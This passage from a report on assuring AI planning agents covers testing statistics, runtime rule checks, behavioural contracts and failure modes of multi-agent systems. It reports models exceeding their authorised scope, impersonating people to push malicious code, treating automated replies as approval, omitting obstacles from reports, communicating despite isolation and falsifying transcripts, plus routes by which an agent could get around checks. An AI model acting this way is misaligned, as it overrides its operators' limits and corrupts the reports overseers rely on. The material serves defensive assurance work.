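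A team can decide which scenarios to repeat by looking at where results vary. *ContractBench* (2026) used a simulated clock and zero temperature to remove most sources of chance, and all three runs gave the same result for 86.6% of model-task pairs. The remaining variation was mostly in a few timing-sensitive tasks, where tight time limits or request-rate limits led agents to try different strategies. For the allocation agent, scenarios with a slow planning system would probably need more repeats than quiet ones.

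Some of the apparent variation between runs may come from the grader. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), complete reruns of agents built on two models gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. When a model-based judge rescored unchanged trajectories from the same two models, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79. A team should rescore some old runs before it attributes all the variation to the agent.

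Richard and colleagues recommend repeating a task with the model version, configuration, tools and initial memory held fixed. This provides a baseline of normal variation, but only for that starting memory. A 15-day simulation that produces 3,000 proposals doesn't meet this condition, because the agent starts each proposal with whatever it has already stored in memory. One misunderstanding on the first day could affect hundreds of later proposals.

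### Errors along a chain

A small error rate per step becomes a large one over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, and the steps are independent, the chance of 50 correct steps in a row is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. To make an error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such tasks, the agent would have to get fewer than about one step in 50,000 wrong.

This calculation is a useful warning against putting too much trust in 99% accuracy per step, but it is a poor forecast because real steps are not independent. The agent's next step depends on what it has already read and written. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text and that these small differences led to different solution strategies.

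Dependence between steps can make the chance of an error-free run higher or lower than 0.61. Suppose 1% of all steps are wrong, but each slip makes ten steps wrong on average. A 50-step run then contains half a wrong step on average, so only about one run in 20 has a slip, and the chance of an error-free run is about 0.95. The chance may be lower than 0.61 if an agent that is 99% accurate on short tasks becomes less accurate once its working context has filled with old reports.

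A wrong step also doesn't always ruin the outcome, as the successful runs in Fan and colleagues' benchmark showed. An agent can notice a mistake and read the orders again. Step accuracy can help developers decide what to fix, but the claim concerns complete proposals, so testers should measure how often those fail instead of multiplying the accuracy of the steps.

### Ten runs out of 122

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed in its *Incident Report* that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet in ten of 122 runs of a cyber security challenge. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and posed as several people to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer stopped it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

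Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions that works reasonably well with small counts, runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. If the true rate were 8.2%, a team that stopped after ten independent runs would have about a 43% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The rate comes from tests under very specific conditions. AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody had specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended scope, although similar behaviour occurred in runs with the necessary instructions.

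The 8.2% also depends on how often AISI ran each model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, which is 21% of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, out of 35 runs. The other five models had none in 44 runs combined, but by the zero-failure formula that is still compatible with a rate of up to 6.6%. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the rate would probably have been much higher.

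Even the Wilson interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes that runs are independent. One agent publicly posted offers to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. An early incident could therefore make a later one more likely.

AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The result doesn't provide a failure rate for an allocation agent, which has different tools and a different task. It does show that a team has to check whether one run can leave something behind for the next. A shared database that testers forgot to reset between simulations would allow this.

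### Failures too rare to test for

Testing can feasibly support a limit of 1 in 1,000, but some failures call for a much lower one. If the fielding authority allowed only one catastrophic proposal in a million, the zero-failure bound would require about three million independent runs without a failure, equivalent to 41 years of service at 200 proposals a day.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, with a target of about one failure in a billion hours. Showing that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. They concluded that statistical testing could not establish such a rate. Running several independently written versions of the software didn't solve the problem, because engineers would then have to show that the versions failed independently,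 which is just as hard to measure at such low rates.

A team can test an AI agent faster than an aircraft by running thousands of copies in parallel, so three million simulated proposals might take only weeks. But the team also needs enough different situations. Concentrating on screening proposals would cut the number by a factor of 100, though the team would still have to write and check 30,000 distinct situations. If software generated them from 50 templates, the agent's weaknesses might cluster by template, and the design effect would then remove most of the benefit of running so many tests.

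Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software reliability researchers in London, reached a similar conclusion the same year. They pointed out that, for someone who starts out knowing very little about a system, a period without failure gives only about even odds of another equally long one. If the allocation agent had made 3,000 clean proposals and the commander had initially considered every failure rate equally likely, the chance that the next 3,000 were also clean would be about 50%. The chance of 6,000 more clean proposals, enough to cover a full 30-day approval, would be about one in three.

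### Adding what people already believe

Most commanders know something about an agent before testing it, perhaps how an earlier version performed or how carefully the team built the control loop. Bayesian inference lets them combine this knowledge with the test results. An assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the tests, then updates those probabilities using the results. This gives the probability that the agent meets the claim, which the 95% limit doesn't.

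The weak point is the prior, the assessor's starting belief, because nobody can say convincingly how probable every possible failure rate is. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues set out in 2011, the assessor needs to state only a partial belief, and the method uses the least favourable prior that fits it.

Suppose an assessor is 80% confident, before the test, that the agent fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 proposals. The least favourable prior places that 80% exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% just above the claim's limit of 1 in 1,000, so the odds that the agent meets the claim start at 4 to 1. A series of n independent runs without a failure multiplies those odds by about e^(0.0009n). To be 95% confident, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes 1,731 such runs.

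The savings depend heavily on the assessor's starting confidence. An assessor who started at 90% would need only 830 runs, and one who started at 50% would need 3,270, which is more than with no prior at all. If the assessor could say only that the failure rate was 80% likely to be below 1 in 1,000, no number of clean runs would raise the guaranteed confidence above 80%. The least favourable prior would then put the 80% probability just below the limit and the other 20% just above it, and test results can hardly distinguish rates that close together.

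That prior is deliberately pessimistic. Some critics would fairly call it absurdly so, since nobody really believes that a failure rate must take one of two values, but it protects the commander from an assessor who chooses a convenient prior distribution.

The objection that the 80% is itself an opinion is harder to answer. For an ordinary component, an engineer might base the figure on years of service by similar parts, but a team using a model released last month has no such record. The team might also count the same evidence twice, by forming its belief from early tests and then including those tests among the clean runs. A team with a deadline also has an incentive to choose 90% instead of 80%, because that saves 900 runs.

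The method is also conservative only about the prior. It still assumes that the runs are independent, so 87 scenarios repeated 20 times each would not count as the 1,731 clean runs.

Conservative Bayesian inference is most useful when the assessor has to defend the prior in writing and show how the conclusion changes if the prior is wrong. A prior strong enough to replace millions of test runs is hard to justify for a language model. It is easier to justify for a short piece of ordinary code that blocks certain proposals, because engineers can inspect the code and perhaps prove what it does.

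## Limits enforced while the agent runs

Test runs estimate how often the allocation agent would propose moving a screening unit without including a warning. A short program between the agent and the staff officer could add the warning regardless of what the model wrote. Richard and colleagues call such rules executable constraints and count them among the narrower claims an assurance case can still support, if the methods mature.

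### How a check works

A model produces only text. Nothing changes in the headquarters until the control loop turns part of that text into a tool call, for example one that sends a proposal to the officer's screen. A check at this point has four steps:

1. The program intercepts the call before the tool receives it.
2. It looks up the facts that the rule depends on, such as the unit's current task.
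3. It compares the call and those facts with the rule.
4. It permits the call, blocks it, changes it or refers it to a person.

*ActGov* (2026) describes a check that first converts the situation into a fixed set of records, so its rules apply to a limited range of values instead of free text. A language model fills in some of the records, for instance by classifying where a parameter came from. The model doesn't decide whether the call goes ahead, but a wrong classification can still lead to a wrong decision.

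*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a developer can require users to confirm any financial transaction above a threshold. For the allocation agent, the trigger would be a proposal to move a unit, the condition would be that the unit is screening the main effort, and the response would be a warning.

Other languages can express rules about the order of events. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes one with terms such as "before" and "after". A program checks rules written in this language against the record of the run so far. The team's earlier rule, which blocks proposals made without a recent query, is of this kind.

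A check on format alone would achieve much less, because a well-formed call can still use the wrong tool or contain a wrong argument (*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, 2026).

### Verifying a rule before fielding

Engineers can prove far more about a short rule than about a large language model. In VeriGuard, a 2025 system by Miculicich and colleagues, developers do the demanding work before deployment by mathematically verifying an explicit policy. While the agent runs, a monitor only has to compare each proposed action with that policy.

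Suppose the team's rule adds a warning to any proposal that moves a screening unit within a set time of the main effort's start. The headquarters database may list the unit as screening, list it with another task or have no entry for its task. The start time may be inside the set period, outside it or missing. That makes nine cases:

| Unit's recorded task | Start inside the period | Start outside the period | No start time recorded |
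|---|---|---|---|
| Screening the main effort | Add warning | Pass unchanged | Add warning |
| Another task | Pass unchanged | Pass unchanged | Pass unchanged |
| No task recorded | Add warning | Pass unchanged | Add warning |

Every proposal to move a unit falls into one of these cases, including reassignments no planner has imagined, so an engineer can check the rule completely in an afternoon. By contrast, supporting the 1 in 1,000 limit by testing took 2,995 independent runs without a failure. The result also holds if the model changes, because the rule doesn't depend on how the model works.

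But the nine cases classify database entries, and the main effort needs a real unit on its flank. Test results cover only a sample of what the agent does, though a realistic test can reveal a problem nobody anticipated. A verified check covers every action in a class, but only as the rule defines that class. An assurance case should treat test results and verified checks as different kinds of evidence, and a perfect record for the check shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of how well the agent understands orders.

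*LEANGUARD* (2026) expresses its policies in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proves that its checker's decisions match the formal meaning of the policy. On a benchmark of simulated customer service, agents built on five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls without the checker and none with it. Because the proof already implied that there would be no forbidden calls with the checker, the test mainly confirms that the checker was connected properly.

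In a separate test of direct prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent hostile instructions, the check reduced the attacks' success rate from 57.9% to 5.9%. If the check worked as proved, the attacks that still succeeded broke no rule in the policy.

Checks need not make an agent less useful. *LEANGUARD* found no significant change in task success when the agent received the violated rule and a hint after each refusal. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that checking simple conditions on a call's arguments and the database could increase task success by stopping errors that would have corrupted the data unnoticed.

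### Contracts with a stated probability

An agent may briefly break some requirements without doing harm, and in those cases blocking every violation could do more harm than good. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) offers a less strict approach, which adapts "design by contract" to systems whose behaviour varies from run to run. Design by contract is a programming method in which developers state what must hold before and after a piece of code runs.

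A behavioural contract has preconditions, invariants on the agent's state, governance rules on its actions, and recovery steps. The invariants and governance rules are either hard, meaning one violation breaches the contract, or soft, meaning the agent has a limited time to recover after a violation. For the allocation agent, a hard rule might require a warning on every proposal that moves a screening unit. A soft rule might forbid relying on a readiness report older than six hours, with a fresh query as the recovery step.

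Let C_hard(t) and C_soft(t) be the shares of hard and soft constraints that the agent meets at step t. Over a session that ends at step T, and given that the preconditions held at the start, the agent satisfies the contract if:

P[C_hard(t) = 1 for every t from 0 to T] ≥ p

P[whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ for some t′ from t to min(t + k, T)] ≥ p

Here p is the promised probability, δ is the share of soft constraints the agent may break at one time, and k is the number of steps allowed for recovery. Bhardwaj suggests a p of at least 0.99 for safety-critical uses and says 0.90 may be enough for advisory agents.

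The allocation agent is formally advisory, so a supplier might choose a 0.90 probability that it completes a session without breaching a hard rule. If a session were one day of 200 proposals, the agent could breach a hard rule on one day in 10. At 0.99 it could do so on one day in 100, or in about 1 in 20,000 proposals if failures are independent. Showing 0.99 by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take 299 independent days without a breach. The promised probability also means little unless the session length is stated, because an agent has more chances to fail in a week than in an hour.

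Bhardwaj gives an example of how recovery helps. An agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99 gets through 100 independent steps without a violation only 36.6% of the time. If it recovers from 95% of violations in time, the chance that no violation goes uncorrected is at least 95%. This second figure allows for violations that are later corrected, so it is no help if the harm comes before the recovery. Once an officer has approved a move without seeing a warning, adding one three steps later may be too late, so the requirement to show the warning belongs under the hard rules.

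Bhardwaj tested the contracts on a benchmark from the same paper, with 200 scenarios and seven models from six vendors, over 1,980 sessions. The checks added less than 10 milliseconds per action. Compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88% to 100%. Recovery from soft violations ranged from 17% to 100%, and the newest models always recovered. The lowest compliance rate, 88%, is well below the 0.99 suggested for safety-critical use, whether it counts sessions, steps or individual constraints.

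The contracts also detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. This gap is largely expected, because an agent with no monitor has little means of detecting them.

### What the warning rule depends on

The warning rule has a gap that the team can find without running it. The claim covers any removal of the screen without warning, at any time, but the rule applies only near the start of the main effort, so the team has to extend the rule or narrow the claim. The rule should also compare the start of the main effort with the period when the unit would be away, because a proposal made two days early can still leave the flank open on the morning of the attack.

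If the team fixes this, the claim will depend largely on whether the database correctly records which unit is screening. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) handles such dependencies by splitting a contract into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. In its example, the assumption is that another service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent keeps refunds within an authorised limit. For the allocation agent, the assumption would be that every screening task is in the database, and the guarantee would be that the agent gives the warning.

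In the earlier figures, 60 of the 6,000 proposals in 30 days involved a screening unit. Even if the model never wrote a warning, the rule would add one to each of those 60 wherever the database entry was correct. Failures would stay under the claim's limit of six as long as the entry was wrong in fewer than one in ten of those cases. That sounds easy for a well-run headquarters, and clerks can check this by calling the units.

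However, an audit of all screening units could give a misleadingly good result. The agent reads the same database as the rule, so it will tend to leave alone any unit listed there as screening and propose moving one whose screening task is missing from it. In the extreme case, the rule would miss every screening unit that the agent tried to move. The auditors should therefore check the units that the agent proposes to move.

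The team must also show that every proposal passes through the check. James Anderson's 1972 computer security study for the US Air Force required this kind of mechanism to be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough to analyse. Current agent systems often fall short of this standard. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of real agent systems, found that 20.5% of the constraints at points relevant to decisions existed only in the prompt, barely less than the 22.1% elsewhere. In one trading system, the prompt instructed the model to choose at most eight indicators with exact names, but the code checked only that the reply contained a tool call.

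The allocation agent could bypass the check without intending to. If it also has a messaging tool, it might tell a subordinate headquarters that the screening unit "appears available", and an officer there might act on the message. A tool added in service could create another bypass. The team can look for bypasses by comparing the moves officers order each day with the proposals the check logged. Any move that began with the agent but is missing from the log bypassed the check.

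Finally, the agent can remove the screen without proposing to move the screening unit. It could send the unit's fuel elsewhere, widen its sector until it can't watch all of it, or move the main effort to a route that nobody is screening. *Sapien* (2026) partly addresses this because its policies describe permitted sequences of calls and can carry values from one call to the next. A sequence rule could catch an agent that first proposes changing a unit's task to "reserve" and then proposes moving it.

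The team still has to think of each sequence. A better rule would check the result, which is whether every exposed flank of the main effort would still have a screen if officers approved this proposal and all pending ones. That covers many more indirect routes, but the program then has to calculate what each unit can see and how long its fuel will last. Each calculation adds an assumption that the assurance case must support.

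When *LEANGUARD* refuses a call, it can automatically search for a nearby one that the policy allows. In force allocation, if the policy blocks moving the screening unit, the nearest permitted alternative might be taking the unit's fuel.

*Sapien* also lets developers write conditions in ordinary language and have a language model judge them. A condition such as "does not weaken protection of the main effort" would cover far more than a formal rule, but a team couldn't verify it in advance. The agent's own model would be a particularly weak judge. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, they failed together on 90.0% of the missions where either failed.

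### Intent and authority

Only a small part of what a commander wants can be written as rules. Suppose the order is to "keep the enemy guessing about our left until the crossing is secure". A program can check whether a unit leaves the left flank before a certain hour, but it can't reliably check whether the enemy is still guessing. Richard and colleagues make the general point that a mission goal in natural language is less specific than a property that engineers can prove, and they recommend applying these methods to the limits of the mission envelope.

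A rule can also conflict with the commander's intent. The commander might deliberately leave a flank exposed to draw the enemy in, and a rule that blocked the move would stop a sound plan. A warning delays the officer by a few seconds but leaves the choice open. Blocks make more sense where no reasonable plan would need an exception, such as when the agent tries to issue an order itself.

The agent might well be able to make that attempt. Richard and colleagues write that an agent exercises whatever authority its tools enable, whether or not a commander has authorised it. The allocation agent is instructed to propose moves, but it may need an account on the planning system to file its drafts, and the same account may have permission to publish orders. The agent would then have more authority in practice than the commander gave it.

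Removing a permission is better than telling the agent not to use it. Developers seldom restrict agents this way, at least in the systems that *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* examined, where only 6.7% of constraints at points relevant to decisions limited what the model was able to do.

### Models that leave their authorised scope

Simulated tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which AISI published on 28 September 2026, suggest that instructions alone won't keep a capable model within its authority. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed unsanctioned attacks on targets outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but GPT-6 Astra still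 occasionally attacked simulated targets outside them.

The 29.2% figure does not estimate how often a staff agent would exceed its orders. AISI tested the model before its public release, with the filters against cyber misuse switched off and no live systems involved. The model may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that GPT-5.5 had a smaller set of tests.

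OpenAI reported the opposite ranking of the two newer models from its own tests, with GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. It noted that models' awareness of being tested limits such results. In one internal test, modelled on the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, Astra never exceeded its authority and Sol did so in 48% of runs, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. Both sets of results could be accurate, since the tests differed. A fielding authority that saw only one set would have chosen the wrong model for the other setting, which is a good reason to limit the agent's permissions whichever model it uses.

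AISI's tests are also relevant to checks that refer a call to a person. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In a headquarters, the check should release a call only after a named officer approves that particular call, and the model shouldn't decide whether a reply counts as approval.

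OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it after internal testing. Eastern Eye reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on accurately telling users what it had done. This shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a model for such reasons, though the public account gives no failure rate or threshold.

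OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. A screening task is such an obstacle for the allocation agent, so the officer's warning should come from the check and the database, even if the model usually mentions the task.

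## When several agents work together

So far the allocation agent has read databases and orders, but in a working headquarters other agents may write much of what it reads. A logistics agent could summarise which units are fit for new tasks, and a planning system could rank the tasks. Even if testers have found each agent acceptable, the commander still needs to know how much of their evidence applies when the agents work together.

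### How engineers carry evidence from parts to the whole

Engineers normally test parts before assemblies. After testing a pump and a valve separately, they can use the test of the cooling circuit to examine how the two interact, without repeating the bench tests. Evidence from each level of assembly carries over to the next, so engineers can run fewer of the expensive tests at the top.

Richard and colleagues identify two conditions for judging a system from tests of its parts. First, each part has to behave in the assembly much as it did in its own tests, and any differences have to be limited and traceable to the integration. Second, engineers have to know how the parts interact well enough to work out what the whole will do. An interface specification makes both possible. If it specifies a valve signal of between 4 and 20 milliamps, for example, a tester can try the whole range on the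 bench.

When two agents work together, no document lists every message one might send the other, because the sender generates text while it runs and the receiver interprets it. Suppose the logistics agent writes that a battalion "is quiet and could support other tasks". "Quiet" could describe an idle battalion or one that is screening the main effort. The allocation agent's testers gave it readiness reports but never a sentence like this, so their results are a poor guide to what it will do next. Engineers therefore can't predict how the pair will behave from two separate test records.

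A team could replace free text between agents with fixed fields, such as a unit's name, task and fuel state. That would restore much of what a specification provides, and it is probably right for the few facts on which the worst failures depend. But staffs want agents partly for their ability to pass on doubts and qualifications that don't fit a form.

Richard and colleagues describe four pathways by which an assembly can depart from what tests of its parts suggest.

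### Behaviour that no single agent explains

Suppose the allocation agent must keep one battalion at full strength in reserve, while the logistics agent sends fuel first to units with active tasks. The reserve has no active task, so its fuel runs low. The allocation agent replaces it with a fresher battalion, which then runs low too. Within days, the two agents have cycled the whole brigade through the reserve, although each did what its designers intended.

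Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), whom Richard and colleagues cite, measured a deliberate version of this. An attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, while each model attacked alone complied less than 3% of the time. This shows that two components can be acceptable separately but unacceptable together. The 43% figure doesn't estimate how often a staff's agents would combine badly by accident, because the attacker was looking for a harmful combination.

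### Sound plans that contradict each other

In the planning scenario, the orchestrator merges plans from the sustainment, strike and intelligence collection subagents. Each plan can be sound on its own assumptions. Here is an invented case in which a brigade has to cross a river from west to east:

| Plan | Where it assumes the brigade is at 06:00 | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainment | On the west bank, waiting to cross | Put the fuel point on the west bank |
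| Strike | Ten kilometres beyond the east bank | Allow artillery to fire freely along the east bank |
| Collection | Crossing at a second bridge to the north | Send the drones to watch the northern bridge |

If the brigade crosses early, its fuel is on the wrong side of the river, and if it crosses late, it arrives in an area where its own artillery is free to fire. A specialist who reviewed any one of these plans could reasonably approve it, because the defect appears only when the plans are combined.

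When human cells wrote such plans, officers from different cells usually talked to each other, and somebody would ask where the brigade was supposed to be. Richard and colleagues point out that the orchestrator now does this coordination, so the checking that happened in those conversations has gone. Because nobody listed that checking as a safeguard, the people running a programme could remove it without noticing.

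### Errors that gain authority

A scout reports possible enemy tanks in a wood, seen briefly in poor light. The intelligence agent leaves out the doubt and writes "enemy tanks in the wood" in its summary. The planning agent infers an armoured threat to the north, and the allocation agent proposes sending the screening unit there. The officer sees three agents in agreement, but all three rely on the scout's one sighting.

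*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures among agents working together to estimate probabilities. In one case, agents later in a pipeline settled on a confident figure without checking whether earlier agents had found any substantial evidence. In another, agents criticised each other's answers until those with the correct minority view abandoned it.

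*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds, on subjects from medicine to finance. Poor group decisions and failures to correct errors outweighed isolated first-round mistakes, and many problems appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Because the collection contains only failures, it can't show how often discussion does more harm than good. It does suggest that component tests could miss such problems, because they mostly measure the answer an agent gives before it has seen any others.

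### How the agents are connected

If three subagents each report to an orchestrator, a fuel warning from one of them reaches the orchestrator in one step. If they work in a chain, two other agents may rewrite the warning first. Even with identical models and instructions, the officer might see the warning in only one of these arrangements.

*MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a related choice, the software framework that runs the agents, calls their tools and handles their errors. The study ran three models in three frameworks on three benchmarks, each with two kinds of task. Scores differed by an average of 14.2 percentage points between the best and worst models in the same framework, and by 12.4 points between the best and worst frameworks for the same model. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.4 on travel tasks in one framework and 59.5 in another.

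GPT-5 mini and one framework failed together in a way that neither did elsewhere. The framework required a tool call at every step, and the model misread an error message and repeated the same failing call up to 23 times. Testing the model in another framework would not have revealed this problem.

These averages need some care because the gap between the best and worst of three noisy scores is always above zero, even if the choice makes no difference. The three models were also mid-priced and similar in capability, and a wider range would probably have made the choice of model matter more. Richard and colleagues cite the work as part of their evidence that how components are connected matters as much as the components, but Emde and colleagues held the connections between agents fixed. Their result supports the narrower point that the framework belongs in the description of the test article.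 A programme that swaps the framework as if it were interchangeable infrastructure may invalidate its evidence.

### What "seven of ten" measured

Richard and colleagues also write that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents report effects smaller than the run-to-run noise, which they take to be each assembly's own variability. The figure, from Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026), has a more limited meaning than Richard and colleagues give it.

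Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared ways of telling an agent about earlier failures by running Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 simulated retail customer-service tasks. On the first attempt at each task there were no earlier failures to report, so two of their setups were equivalent, but one still beat the other by 10 percentage points. When they repeated the experiment, the gap was zero. Pooling both runs gave a gap of 5 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 12.

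Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then compared ten published gains from eight other papers with the upper limit of 12 points, and seven were smaller. Nobody measured the noise of those other designs in their own settings, and one of the gains is in a text-similarity score instead of a success rate. With the same model on 30 airline tasks, the gaps between setups shrank to about zero, so the 12-point limit doesn't apply even to a neighbouring benchmark. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy say that the comparison is "not a verdict on the underlying systems" and that any of the gains may be real.

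The experiment is more useful as a warning about test size. Another pair of setups differed by 18 points in the first round, a statistically significant result, and by 3 points in the opposite direction in the second. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate how many tasks a team would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement over a 50% success rate, if it ran both versions on the same tasks. Detecting a gain of 20 points would take 61 tasks, 10 points would take 249, and 5 points would take about 1,000. A team running an exercise with a dozen scenarios could therefore miss quite a large effect of adding a subagent, or find one that doesn't exist.

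### Fourteen ways for a team of agents to fail

The best-known catalogue of such failures comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They developed it by analysing 150 recorded runs closely with expert annotators. Agreement between annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model-based judge then helped to extend the labels to more than 1,600 runs from seven frameworks. The catalogue has 14 failure modes:

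| Category | Failure modes | Example in a planning headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | The supply subagent starts choosing targets |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against its own reasoning | The supply subagent leaves out a fuel shortage |
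| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly | The orchestrator approves the merged plan without comparing force positions |

The runs covered coding, mathematics and general assistant tasks, and used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The failure frequencies from these runs shouldn't guide a military test plan, and they have also changed between revisions. *Maat* (2026), which proposes checks at handovers, omits them for that reason. The list of failure modes will stay useful longer than the percentages, because a newer model can still fail to mention a fuel shortage.

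*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the catalogue to newer models carrying out investigations. Incorrect checking separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other mode. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, it occurred in 94% and 50%. Part of that gap follows almost by definition, since an agent that checks a wrong answer and submits it anyway has checked incorrectly. But a planning team that relies on its agents to check their own work should expect the check to fail in many of the runs where it is needed.

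### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep fully isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

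An assurance case would probably have listed "each agent runs alone" as an assumption. A team should instead treat it as a claim and look for evidence against it, for example by trying to pass a message between two copies through every service they share. The claim also matters in peaceful staff work. Two copies of the allocation agent in neighbouring headquarters might use the same planning database, and a remark that one leaves beside a unit's entry could change what the other proposes.

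The incident also undermines limits based on what one agent can do. METR found that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. A test of a single copy would not have measured what the group could do. As with AISI's runs, testers couldn't treat these 1,200 as independent trials.

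Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. An assurance case should therefore cite logs only if the agents can't edit them.

None of these figures can be taken as a rate for staff agents. The participants were given cyber tasks, many of which were accidentally impossible, and one of the models was an unusually persistent internal model. METR's investigators also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

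### Testing the assembly

Testers can start by testing the agents together and varying how they are organized. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that never communicate, agents under an orchestrator, agents that exchange messages as peers, and a hybrid of the last two. A planning team could run the same river crossing under each of these five arrangements. Using three frameworks and three models would bring the total to 45 configurations. Combinatorial designs would reduce that number, but they rely on the assumption that faults depend on only a few factors at once, which Richard and colleagues note that nobody has validated for systems of agents.

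The results are most informative when compared with a prediction. If three subagents each produce a sound plan in 95% of scenarios, and their errors are independent, all three plans should be sound in about 86% of scenarios. If the merged plan is sound in only 60%, the team knows that combining the plans causes many of the failures.

Fault injection at handovers can show where errors get through. The testers take a message from a clean run, change one detail and let the run continue. They might delete "possible" from the tank report, change the name of the bridge or remove the fuel warning. They then record whether any agent notices the error and whether it reaches the officer. Cemri and colleagues' failure modes provide a first list of faults, and a military team would add its own, such as a position that is six hours old.

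Injecting errors into messages measures how well the assembly catches them, but how often agents introduce errors themselves has to be measured in ordinary runs. If agents damaged 1 in 100 messages and the assembly caught 90% of those, 1 in 1,000 messages would still pass on an error.

Structured delegation records make errors easier to trace. At each handover, the system records who gave which agent what authority, what the task was and where each statement came from. A record for the tank report would show the officer that the three agents that agreed had all relied on a single source. Without such a record, even specialists can take a long time to find the cause of an error. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in failed runs, then had to discuss every uncertain label until they agreed. *MAESTRO* (2026)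 found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, and that model-based judges can disagree about the cause.

Richard and colleagues describe a design for independent validation, proposed by Chang and Geng, in which separate validation agents inspect messages between agents before release and the system can reverse actions that depended on a bad message. They add that such checks catch malformed or out-of-range messages but can miss a message that is well formed and wrong. The three river-crossing plans would all pass these checks.

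A fixed rule would do better there. *Maat* includes a check that successive handovers describe the same entity consistently. For the river crossing, ordinary code could compare the brigade's position and time in all three plans and block the merge if either differed. Each subagent would have to state its assumptions in fixed fields, but it could still state one position and plan from another. Fault injection is a good way to find out how often that happens.

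All this evidence describes a particular team of agents. Reid and colleagues (2025), whom Richard and colleagues quote, warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They would reopen the assurance of the whole system whenever an agent joins or the structure changes, rather than certify only the new agent. This rule is sound but laborious, and an orchestrator that creates subagents as it works could trigger it several times an hour. A workable assurance case would state in advance which kinds of subagent the orchestrator may create, how many, and with which tools. The assurance team would test across that range and reopen the case for anything outside it.

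### One model behind many agents

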